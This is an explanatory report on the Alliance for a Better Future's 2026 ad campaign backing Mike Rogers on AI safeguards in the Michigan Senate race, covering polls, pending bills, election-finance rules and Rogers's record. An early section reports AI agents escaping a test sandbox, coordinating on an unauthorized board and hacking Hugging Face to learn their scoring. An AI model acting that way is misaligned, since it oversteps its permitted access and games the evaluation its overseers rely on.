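# The Alliance for a Better Future ad campaign for Mike Rogers on AI safeguards in the 2026 Michigan Senate race

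## The Michigan Senate race and the AI debate in September 2026

On September 18, 2026, the Alliance for a Better Future (ABF), a conservative coalition that wants stronger rules on artificial intelligence, announced a seven-figure ad campaign in Michigan. The group praised Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, for calling for a national security framework on AI, and contrasted him with his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed. The campaign is notable mainly because hardly anyone in the country was yet running ads about AI's dangers, and because four days earlier President Donald Trump, who had endorsed Rogers, had called the fear of AI a hoax.

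### The seat and the nominees

The seat belonged to Gary Peters, a Democrat who entered the Senate in 2015 and announced in January 2025 that he would not run again. Michigan is closely divided. In 2024 it voted for Trump but also elected a Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, to its other Senate seat.

Rogers ran against Slotkin that year and lost by about 19,000 votes. He is a former Army officer and FBI agent who served in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2015 and chaired its Intelligence Committee for the last four of those years. That background gives him some standing to talk about AI as a security matter.

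El-Sayed is an epidemiologist with a medical degree who has run the health departments of Detroit and Wayne County. He lost the 2018 Democratic primary for governor to Gretchen Whitmer. He campaigned for Medicare for All, a plan to give everyone government health insurance, and in August 2026 he won a close primary against Congresswoman Haley Stevens, who held more moderate views.

The primary left some Democrats unhappy, and Rogers courted their votes. Michigan Public's *Michigan's Republican US Senate candidate launches group of Democratic supporters* describes an event in Detroit that August at which a rabbi, a Democratic state representative and others publicly supported him. El-Sayed's spokesperson replied that Rogers would "rubber-stamp Trump's reckless agenda". An ad showing Rogers in favor of AI safeguards suited that contest because it distanced him slightly from the president on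 an issue that worried voters of both parties.

### How AI became a campaign subject

The worry had grown quickly over the summer. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

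The fullest outside account came a month later from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety lab Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. The attack did little harm. Hugging Face closed the two routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a report on the education site DeepLearning.AI. People were alarmed because so many agents had cooperated on an attack no one had asked for.

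In early September, staff at the AI companies also voiced alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Other current and former employees of both companies publicly expressed similar fears.

Then, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He granted that it had done little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same disposition could be catastrophic,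 and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timetable is his own judgment, and the essay's opening argument gives no calculation for it.

His plan concerned frontier AI, the most capable models of the moment, which only a handful of companies build. It had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
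2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes certain kinds of coordination between companies difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said that "pacing" does not mean halting training, whereas campaigners use "pause" to mean a halt to either training or releasing frontier models. Explaining why he had changed his mind, he wrote that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems go wrong. He compared the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considered current models worth studying and thought an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce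 the danger. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon echoed the call for a slowdown. ABF would use a clip of Amodei in its Michigan ad.

Trump answered on Monday, September 14, with six posts on Truth Social. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote, and he likened the fear of an AI takeover to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia and to warnings about global warming. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, he called opponents of AI and data centers "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and said Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles during an interview with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

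Alongside the insults, Trump argued that a slowdown would give up America's lead over China and that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He said the only "guardrails" AI needed were a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked why the heads of an industry would seek rules that could bankrupt it, and his adviser David Sacks offered an answer. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election season. A Republican candidate who called for federal AI safeguards in mid-September was therefore taking up a cause that the president had just described as a plot.

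### Congress without a plan

A senator elected in November would have entered a Congress that had not settled on federal rules for AI. Several bipartisan proposals existed, but according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), none had enough support to advance.

| Sponsors | Chamber | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | House | Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, with information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk"; state laws on AI development give way for three years |
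| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | House | Powerful frontier models must have a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security may order shutdowns |
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced AI and evaluates dangers that include loss of control |
| John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Senate | Text not yet released; aides said it built on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability |

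The summer's events had spurred these efforts. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and named the break-in as an example. Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter demanding a vote, first reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). According to anonymous sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Coxon's resignation was a major reason for the talks between Klobuchar, Thune and the Republican Ted Cruz. Thune and Klobuchar had already taken a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, so the resignation more likely revived their work than started it.

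Congress had little time to pass AI legislation, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after Election Day. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and House leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said of the AI companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because of China. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately", but NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats were content to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January.

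Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, caused further division, including among Republicans. The Trump administration and House Republican leaders wanted it, arguing that companies cannot work under fifty sets of rules. Many Democrats opposed it, as did Republicans who support states' rights. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, told NPR that Texas, Florida and Utah had been "leading the charge" in holding AI companies to account while Congress did nothing.

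The phrase "national security framework" is therefore fairly loose. A Homeland Security shutdown power would fit it well, and an Energy Department testing program might. Trahan, however, recommended her bill because it put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". A politician could favor strong federal safeguards and still disagree with most others who favored them.

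### The Politico poll

A Politico poll published on September 16 found that 63% of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that "advanced AI could destroy humanity". Seventeen percent called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. News reports repeated the 63% figure, often as "two thirds". The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

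The headline number suggests stronger concern than most respondents expressed, because its largest group chose "moderate" and only 37% chose a higher level of risk. Public First also began its interviews the day after Amodei's essay appeared and was still conducting them when Trump replied, so people answered while the argument was under way. Still, the concern crossed party lines. Among those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk. So did 60% of Trump's voters, which means most of them did not share his view that the danger was invented. Only 26% of all respondents thought that AI leaders issued their warnings as marketing, while about half thought the warnings were sincere.

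Respondents were more divided on what to do. Offered a choice, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the sake of the benefits. Harris voters favored the pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters split 44% to 40%, but subgroups have a larger margin of error, so that gap means little. A Republican in Michigan could therefore warn his own voters about AI with some confidence, but he had less reason to promise them a pause.

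Lesniewski (2026) wrote in *At the Races* on September 17 that AI showed no sign of overtaking the economy in voters' minds. Candidates talked about what data centers cost consumers, and 61% of likely voters in a New York Times/Siena University poll at least somewhat opposed building them. Ads about the risks of AI itself were rare, though Lesniewski named one exception, by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. ABF announced its Michigan campaign on September 18.

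### How outside groups pay for election ads

American law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate, but not how much a group may spend without coordinating with the candidate's campaign. Most of this outside spending goes through two kinds of organization.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that works for "social welfare". It may do some election work as long as politics is not its primary activity, and it generally does not have to name its donors. It may also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit as the donor, so the original donors can stay hidden.

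If a group expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign, its ad is an independent expenditure. The usual test is whether the ad contains words such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat", though the FEC also counts an ad that a reasonable person could take only as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. Groups must report this spending to the FEC. The report is due within 48 hours once spending reaches $10,000, or within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last weeks before the election.

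An issue ad praises or criticizes a politician on some subject without mentioning the election. It may end by asking viewers to call and thank the politician. For most of the year, a group can run such ads without reporting them to the FEC.

Within 60 days of a general election, a group that spends more than $10,000 in a year on broadcast, cable or satellite ads naming a federal candidate must report the spending within 24 hours if the ads can reach at least 50,000 people in the state or district. The law calls these ads electioneering communications, and the requirement applies whether or not they ask for a vote. Ads that run only online are exempt. The reports reveal little about who paid, because a nonprofit corporation has to list only donors who gave $1,000 or more to fund such ads. The 60-day period before the November 3, 2026 election began on September 4, two weeks before ABF announced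 its campaign.

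## The Alliance for a Better Future: who runs it and what it wants

ABF launched on March 23, 2026, with a video, a poll and a plan to spend at least $10 million that year. It announced its Michigan ads less than six months later. The people behind it had been working together since the summer of 2025, when they fought an attempt in Congress to override state AI laws.

### A group chat against preemption

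In the spring of 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. The ban would also have voided existing state AI laws. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Brad Littlejohn describes how a good share of the couple of dozen people then working on conservative AI policy joined a Signal group chat to stop the ban. Littlejohn works at American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to rely less on free markets. The group was angriest that Congress proposed to cancel the states' rules without writing any of its own.

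The Senate removed the ban on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Littlejohn credits a bipartisan coalition and claims a "non-trivial role" for members of the chat. That is a participant's judgment, though a fairly modest one. The count overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it had no chance.

The group expected another attempt, and in early September 2025 it met to prepare under the working name "Conservative AI Policy Coalition". Its slogan became "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress could override state AI laws if it passed strong protections of its own for families, workers and communities. Until then, members would push for state laws, such as age limits on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

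Pressure for preemption returned, much of it from the president and his allies. Trump called for a single federal standard, and a conservative nonprofit named Building America's Future bought six-figure ads urging Congress to pass one, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. The White House also tried at least twice to block state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*. Three days before ABF launched, the administration released an AI framework that called for measures to protect children but that Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* described as "light-touch". ABF therefore launched in opposition to the White House on an issue that divided Republicans.

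### Leaders and members

To turn the chat into an organization, Littlejohn and his allies went to Tim Estes, who runs an AI company and is a prominent campaigner for children's online safety. Estes became ABF's chairman. The chief executive is Janet Kelly, a political operative who was Virginia's secretary of health and human resources under Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin. Littlejohn returned to his job at American Compass but chairs ABF's policy council.

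That council has representatives from nine organizations, according to the launch release, Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). Besides Littlejohn's employer, the release names five:

- the Family Policy Alliance, a Christian conservative group that works through allied councils in the states;
- the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography;
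- the Institute for Family Studies;
- American Principles Project, a socially conservative advocacy group;
- the Heritage Foundation, one of the most influential conservative think tanks in Washington.

Heritage probably does not belong on the list. Axios repeated its name, and a week later so did *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*, a Fox News report (Macias, 2026). But the Daily Signal added a correction to Mitchell's story: "Heritage is not part of the Alliance." Heritage founded the Daily Signal and ran it until 2024, so its editors were well placed to find out. Someone from Heritage may have sat on the council without the institution joining, or ABF may have announced the name too early. Without Heritage, the coalition consists mostly of groups concerned with family life and sexual morality, and few of them had worked on frontier AI.

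### Money and legal form

ABF said it would spend its eight-figure budget on advertising and on lobbying in Washington and the state capitals. It did not identify any donors in its launch release, and the coverage that followed did not identify any either.

ABF's legal form is also unclear. It calls itself an "advocacy organization", which is not a category in tax or election law. It lobbies and runs ads about politicians, which is typical work for a 501(c)(4), so it is probably one. Its annual tax return would confirm this, but a nonprofit whose first full year was 2026 has until May 2027 to file. If ABF is a 501(c)(4), the public copy of its return will omit donors' names.

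This is awkward for a group that complains about money in politics. In ABF's own launch poll, 86% of voters agreed that billionaires were "buying off politicians" to keep AI unrestricted. Nothing suggests that an AI company funds ABF, but a viewer in Michigan had little way to check.

### What ABF asks for

At its launch, ABF offered principles but no draft bill, and it was most specific about children. Its launch video used parents' testimony to Congress about chatbots that harmed their children and in some cases coached them toward suicide. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina who lost his son to sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), argued that "we dropped the ball" on protecting children from social media despite having more than 20 years to do it.

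Kelly gave a more detailed list in a September 4 op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *AI that works for Americans* (2026). She wanted to protect children and the elderly from sexualized chats, suicide coaching and scams, and to keep financial information private. Littlejohn would add more control for parents and classroom software designed for learning rather than for holding pupils' attention.

ABF also wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, at least until Congress does better. Littlejohn defends this with federalism and subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level of government able to make them. The coalition also has a practical reason to favor state regulation, since its members are strong in state capitals. Craig DeRoche, a former speaker of the Michigan House, promised in *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids* (2026) that the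 two groups would supply policy frameworks and advocacy tools to the alliance's state councils.

Third, ABF opposes legal immunity for AI companies. Kelly accused the companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty", and Estes called for protections that "balance corporate power with liability and responsibility". In ABF's poll, 88% of voters agreed that the government should hold companies liable if their AI gives inaccurate or dangerous information that leads to harm, and 87% would extend liability to a company's leaders if a court found its technology responsible for a child's suicide. ABF did not say what a family would have to prove. A politician could endorse its principle and mean either that companies should pay only when they were careless or, far more strictly, that they should pay for any harm their chatbots cause.

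On national security, the subject of the Michigan ad, ABF's early demands were vague. Littlejohn wrote of protecting "our digital borders from foreign adversaries" and of stopping billionaires from building AI that endangers the country for profit. Kelly's op-ed was more relevant to the summer's events. She wanted agents "kept on a leash" so that none could cause harm unnoticed. That would be a reasonable one-line response to the Hugging Face break-in, though she did not mention it. She also did not say who would control the agents or how anyone would test the controls.

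Ten days before Trump's "Hoax Buster" posts, however, ABF's chief executive praised him for preparing an executive order that would "provide national security guardrails for AI". ABF later used similar language when it praised Rogers for a national security framework. The similarity may have made the ad safer for Rogers, whom Trump had endorsed.

ABF also wants AI to support workers rather than replace them, and it objects to writers and artists having to "train their own replacements". Littlejohn complained that technology companies pass the costs of their ambitions on to the communities least able to bear them.

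### The ads of September 14

ABF's September advertising began with ads about national politicians. Brennan (2026), in *Seven-figure blitz as GOP embraces push to compete with China*, reported on September 14 that the ads praised three Republican lawmakers for balancing innovation with safeguards. They also criticized Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, both on the left of the Democratic side. A "seven-figure" campaign costs at least $1 million and less than $10 million.

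Fox's summary of the story does not name the three Republicans. The file name of its lead picture, "collins-sanders-split", suggests that one was named Collins, but Congress had two Republicans with that name, Senator Susan Collins of Maine and Representative Mike Collins of Georgia.

Sanders was a natural target that month. He had a new bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, aimed at AI far more capable than people, and conservatives were already attacking it. *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, argued that the bill served Big Tech's own marketing and put American leadership at risk. Sanders had also endorsed El-Sayed, so an argument against Sanders on AI was easy to reuse in Michigan.

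ABF's choice of opponents had changed since March, when it presented itself as the enemy of Big Tech and of politicians who shielded it. That month, the polling firm OnMessage Public Strategies asked likely voters to choose between two hypothetical candidates. One supported AI innovation but wanted safeguards for the public, especially minors. The other said the US could not restrict AI because China would get ahead. The first won by 77% to 13%. The wording favored ABF's side, since the first candidate supported both innovation and child safety while the second only rejected restrictions. The question also shows which opponents ABF then expected to face. By September, its ads were attacking politicians who wanted to restrict AI more than ABF did, a contest the poll had not tested.

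Kelly explained the shift in her op-ed. She blamed "a wave of doomerism" for convincing many Americans that the only responsible course was to stop AI, hand it completely to Washington or wait for Europe to write the rules. "If we hesitate, we don't get a safer world," she wrote, because China would then control the technology. The losing candidate in the poll had made the same argument about China, but Kelly still wanted guardrails, because she thought people adopt technology they trust and trustworthy American AI would win abroad.

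Not all of Kelly's historical examples help her case. She pointed out that Americans did not ban cars but added brakes and traffic lights. She also cited aerospace and medicine as industries that operate under rules, but a federal agency has to approve a new airliner or drug before a company can sell it, which is much stricter than anything she proposed for AI. Someone who took that comparison seriously could end up closer to Sanders's position than to ABF's.

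Under federal election law, television ads that attacked only Sanders did not count as electioneering communications, because he was not on the ballot in 2026. An ad about Ocasio-Cortez could count only if it reached her New York district, and an ad praising a Republican could count only if that person was running and the ad reached voters in that race. A group can therefore spend heavily on ads about national figures shortly before an election and report little of that spending to the FEC.

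Like ABF, Public First Action rewarded Republicans for their position on AI safety. It announced a $15 million project for Republicans who backed guardrails, including Hawley, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

### "Pro-AI" or "tougher AI rules"

Fox headlined Brennan's story "Pro-AI group props up GOP, targets Bernie Sanders with new ad campaign". In March, Axios had described the same group as pushing for tougher rules. Both descriptions have some basis, but Axios's is more informative about the laws ABF wants.

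ABF is in favor of AI. Kelly wrote that it could be the most "life-saving technology the world has ever seen", and she wants American companies to win. ABF's position looks friendly to the industry compared with a bill that would ban superintelligence.

Fox had already used the term "pro-AI" for a group with nearly opposite aims. In March, Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* applied it to Innovation Council Action, a group championed by David Sacks that planned to support candidates who favored deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter rules. ABF wants companies to face lawsuits and state regulators. Macias, also at Fox, had described ABF as "pushing for AI safeguards" only days after it appeared. Readers who first learned of ABF from September's headline would probably have misjudged what it had been doing since March.

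Axios's label fits ABF's demands on children, liability and state law, all of which go beyond what the White House wanted. The label fits less well on frontier AI, where ABF asked for few requirements that a company could violate.

### The letter to the Senate

Two days after Fox reported on the ads, and two days before ABF announced its Michigan campaign, a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate party leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories wrote that frontier AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and set out the minimum they expected from any federal framework.

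ABF did not sign the letter. The Alliance for Secure AI, a different organization with a similar name, did. Of the groups ABF had named as members of its council, only the Institute for Family Studies signed. Most of the other signatories were AI safety organizations, such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, or consumer and progressive groups, such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. ABF may have stayed out because of who else signed, because it disagreed with the text, or because nobody asked it. Its published demands differ from the letter's on several points.

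| Subject | ABF | The September 16 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for advanced AI | American guardrails, with no stated author or enforcer | Government sets binding, enforceable federal standards |
| Testing | Agents "kept on a leash"; no audit requirement | Mandatory independent audits |
| State laws | Congress may override them if it provides strong protections | Federal law is a minimum, and states may go further |
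| Liability | Companies answer for harm to users | Not among the minimum demands |
| Children and chatbots | The central demand | Deserves attention, but outside the minimum |

The first two rows matter most for frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and they wanted the government to be able to examine models and require changes. ABF had not asked for binding federal standards, and Kelly had written twelve days earlier against handing AI "completely over to Washington". Such standards need not go that far, and the Institute for Family Studies evidently saw no conflict between belonging to ABF's council and signing the letter.

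The two positions on state laws sound alike but could lead to opposite votes. If Congress passed strict rules for children's chatbots in exchange for canceling every state AI law, the deal might satisfy ABF's "no preemption without protection" but would fail the letter's test, because states could no longer add their own rules. The Obernolte–Trahan bill in the House, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, also fails the letter's test. Whether it meets ABF's depends on whether requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks counts as protection.

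## The Michigan ad: its script, its claims and its contrast with El-Sayed

In Michigan, ABF attached its general case for guardrails to a particular candidate. Breitbart, a conservative news site that supports Trump, broke the story on September 18. The ad makes five points, in this order:

1. AI may be moving too fast.
2. Dario Amodei of Anthropic appears in a clip.
3. Rogers chaired the House Intelligence Committee.
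4. He has called for a national security framework on AI.
5. AI safety will be a top priority for him.

Viewers can check the ad's claims about what Amodei said, what office Rogers held and what he called for. The opening line is a judgment, softened by "may", and the last line is a promise. ABF also implies that Rogers's years on the committee prepared him to deal with AI, but whether they did depends on what he did there.

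### The opening line and the Amodei clip

The opening line is almost impossible to disprove, but it is slightly odd coming from ABF. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Janet Kelly, had warned in her op-ed that hesitation would hand the technology to China. The two messages are compatible if "too fast" means faster than the safeguards, which is close to what ABF usually argues. But a viewer could just as easily take it to mean that the companies should slow down, which is what Amodei was asking for.

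The clip probably comes from an interview that Amodei gave CBS the weekend his essay appeared. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he describes the speed of AI development as a "warning sign" that calls for serious safeguards. *Sunday Morning* covered the interview on September 13, five days before ABF's announcement, and the accompanying article, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), quotes him as saying, "We need to slow down." The essay was a 3,800-word text, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), so ABF needed footage from somewhere else. The CBS interview fits in timing and subject, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Amodei has talked about the pace of AI on camera many times. If this interview is the source, ABF finished its ad in less than a week.

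It was fair to use Amodei to support the opening line. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), he wanted the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. However, he was not talking about Michigan, and he proposed his own three-step plan for the industry. Someone can agree with him about the speed of AI without endorsing Rogers's framework.

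It also doesn't commit anyone to a pause. Amodei had distinguished "pacing" from a halt to training, and in November, in the second part of his essay, he opposed a general pause outright. El-Sayed had called for one, so on that question Amodei was closer to ABF than to El-Sayed. But El-Sayed had also cited researchers at Amodei's company, Anthropic, to support his position. According to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*, he made his call after several of them warned that AI could go rogue and wipe out humanity.

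Amodei was also an awkward source for ABF. In its September op-ed in the Washington Examiner, the group had argued that those who stand to profit soonest from a technology "are not the best stewards of policy in any period of innovation", a description that clearly fits the head of a frontier AI company. ABF could answer that a warning is more believable coming from someone whose business would suffer if people acted on it. But Sacks and other critics argued that such warnings serve the companies' interests.

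ABF was also using a clip of Amodei to help elect a candidate endorsed by Trump, who had mocked Amodei by name and called fear of AI a hoax four days before the announcement. The ad's focus on security made this easier, because Rogers could sound worried about AI without taking sides in Trump's quarrel with Anthropic.

### What Rogers did as Intelligence chairman

The claim about Rogers's office is true. He chaired the House Intelligence Committee from January 2011 to January 2015. *Mike Rogers wants a job in the US Senate* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes his campaign as saying he "made his greatest mark in Congress" there. Over his 14 years in the House, he sponsored eight bills that became law, on subjects from national security spending to emergency preparedness.

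The committee oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other intelligence agencies. In those years its main concerns about technology were hacking, Chinese equipment and government surveillance. Advanced AI was still a research subject, so Rogers's record can show only how he approached other new threats.

His best-known bill was the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, or CISPA, which he introduced in November 2011 with Dutch Ruppersberger of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat. American companies were losing trade secrets to foreign hackers, and the intelligence agencies often knew things about the attackers that the victims did not. CISPA would have let the agencies give classified threat information to approved companies. In return, companies could have shared what they saw on their own networks with each other and with the government. Taking part would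 have been voluntary, and companies that acted in good faith would have been immune from lawsuits over sharing the information or over decisions they based on it.

Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the bill overrode existing privacy laws. A company could have handed over customers' emails or browsing records along with technical data, and the information could have ended up with the NSA, a military agency. The Obama administration threatened a veto, citing the same privacy concern and complaining that the bill did nothing to secure power grids and other critical infrastructure.

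The House passed CISPA by 248 votes to 168 in April 2012. Rogers and Ruppersberger reintroduced the bill the next year with some added privacy provisions, and the House passed it by 288 to 127, again despite a veto threat. The Senate did not vote on either version. Congress passed a related information-sharing law in December 2015, almost a year after Rogers had left. With CISPA, Rogers took a technological threat seriously early on and won votes from both parties for a response, but he did not get it enacted.

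CISPA also shows what kind of response Rogers preferred. It relied on cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies and set no security standards for companies. A similar AI law would encourage developers to report dangerous incidents and protect them from liability when they did. That could be useful, since the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in largely through the companies' own disclosures. But the law would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it. The immunity would also be awkward for ABF, which accuses AI companies of seeking "legal amnesty". CISPA's immunity was narrower than that, because it covered the handling of threat information and not harm done by a company's products. Still, Rogers had been willing to limit companies' liability in return for their cooperation.

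The committee's investigation of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, supports the ad better. Rogers and Ruppersberger published the results in October 2012, after about a year. They concluded that the companies could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence and that their equipment therefore posed a security risk. They recommended that the government keep the companies' parts out of its systems, that regulators block them from buying American firms, and that private network operators look for other suppliers.

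According to the podcast Some Future Day's blurb for an interview with Rogers, the committee concluded that the companies were serving as arms of the Chinese government and had stolen American trade secrets. The public report was more careful, dealing largely with the companies' failure to answer questions about their ownership, financing and ties to the Communist Party. On intellectual property, it accused Huawei of at least "reckless disregard" for other companies' rights.

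Huawei replied that the committee had relied on rumor and speculation. The committee's public report documented no case of either company using its equipment to spy on Americans, and part of the evidence was in a classified annex that outsiders could not assess. Some critics also suspected protectionism, since American competitors stood to gain. Rogers answered that a network operator cannot wait for proof, because by then the equipment is already in place. Later governments mostly came to share his view. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' equipment, and other countries also imposed restrictions. These measures made Rogers look early on the policy, though they did not prove that Huawei had spied.

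Even so, Slotkin's ads in the 2024 race accused Rogers of helping Chinese technology companies. *Republican Ads Slam Slotkin for Secret Deal With Chinese Battery Company*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that Rogers called the ads false and sent cease-and-desist letters. The Alliance ad recalled his chairmanship, the period when his record on China was strongest.

The Huawei inquiry resembles part of the AI problem because officials again have to judge a complicated technology from incomplete evidence, and may act too late if they wait for proof of harm. But the danger in 2012 came from foreign suppliers, and the remedy was to keep them out, while the companies behind the summer's AI alarms were American. Keeping Chinese models out of federal systems would have done nothing about OpenAI's agents. A chairman's experience with foreign threats is therefore a weaker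 qualification for supervising domestic laboratories, unless he is willing to supervise them too.

Rogers's record on surveillance gives some reason for doubt. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Rogers defended the program as legal, effective and well supervised. That July he helped defeat an amendment by Justin Amash, another Michigan Republican, to end the bulk collection. It failed 205 to 217. In 2014 he and Ruppersberger proposed that the government stop holding the records in bulk and leave them with the phone companies. This was a real change of position, though privacy groups thought their bill too weak.

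Supporters could reasonably reply that the chairman had access to secret information his critics lacked. The critics thought he had become too close to the agencies he was meant to oversee. Gibbons reported that El-Sayed made a similar case in 2026, citing Rogers's support for the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that expanded surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. A security framework for AI would probably give the same agencies more authority over a technology that is also very useful for surveillance, so voters who disliked Rogers's record on the NSA had a reason to ask what limits he would put on it.

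### The framework and the promise

The ad presents Rogers's call for a national security framework as the natural next step after his chairmanship. That call comes from a September statement. In a separate, earlier statement, Rogers for Senate's *ROGERS APPLAUDS WHITE HOUSE AI FRAMEWORK THAT ESTABLISHES GLOBAL LEADERSHIP*, he praised the White House's plan for a "consistent, national framework", which was mainly about innovation, children's safety online, electric bills and competition with China. A single national standard can also mean the end of state AI laws, which the people behind ABF had been defending since 2025. Viewers who heard only the word "framework" could not tell which of these ideas they were supporting.

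"Top priority" is harder to assess because it does not specify a bill, a deadline or a power that the government should have. A senator could honor it with anything from a speech to holding up other business until Congress required tests of frontier models. Voters could hold Rogers to the promise if ABF took the words from him, but if ABF wrote them itself, they are only the group's prediction, which he was free to disown. Rogers lost on November 3, so he never had the chance to keep the promise.

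### The contrast with El-Sayed

None of the ad's five points is about El-Sayed. ABF may have drawn its contrast with him in a closing line, in a second ad or only in the statement accompanying the announcement. The exact wording is also unclear.

El-Sayed had been skeptical of AI throughout his campaign, but viewers who hear only that Rogers will make AI safety a top priority may assume that his opponent will not. On September 9, nine days before ABF's announcement, El-Sayed called for a pause in AI development and described the situation as a "break glass moment", the Washington Examiner reported. He had also called for government ownership of the technology and a tax on AI companies' stock. His proposals would have constrained the companies much more than anything ABF had asked for.

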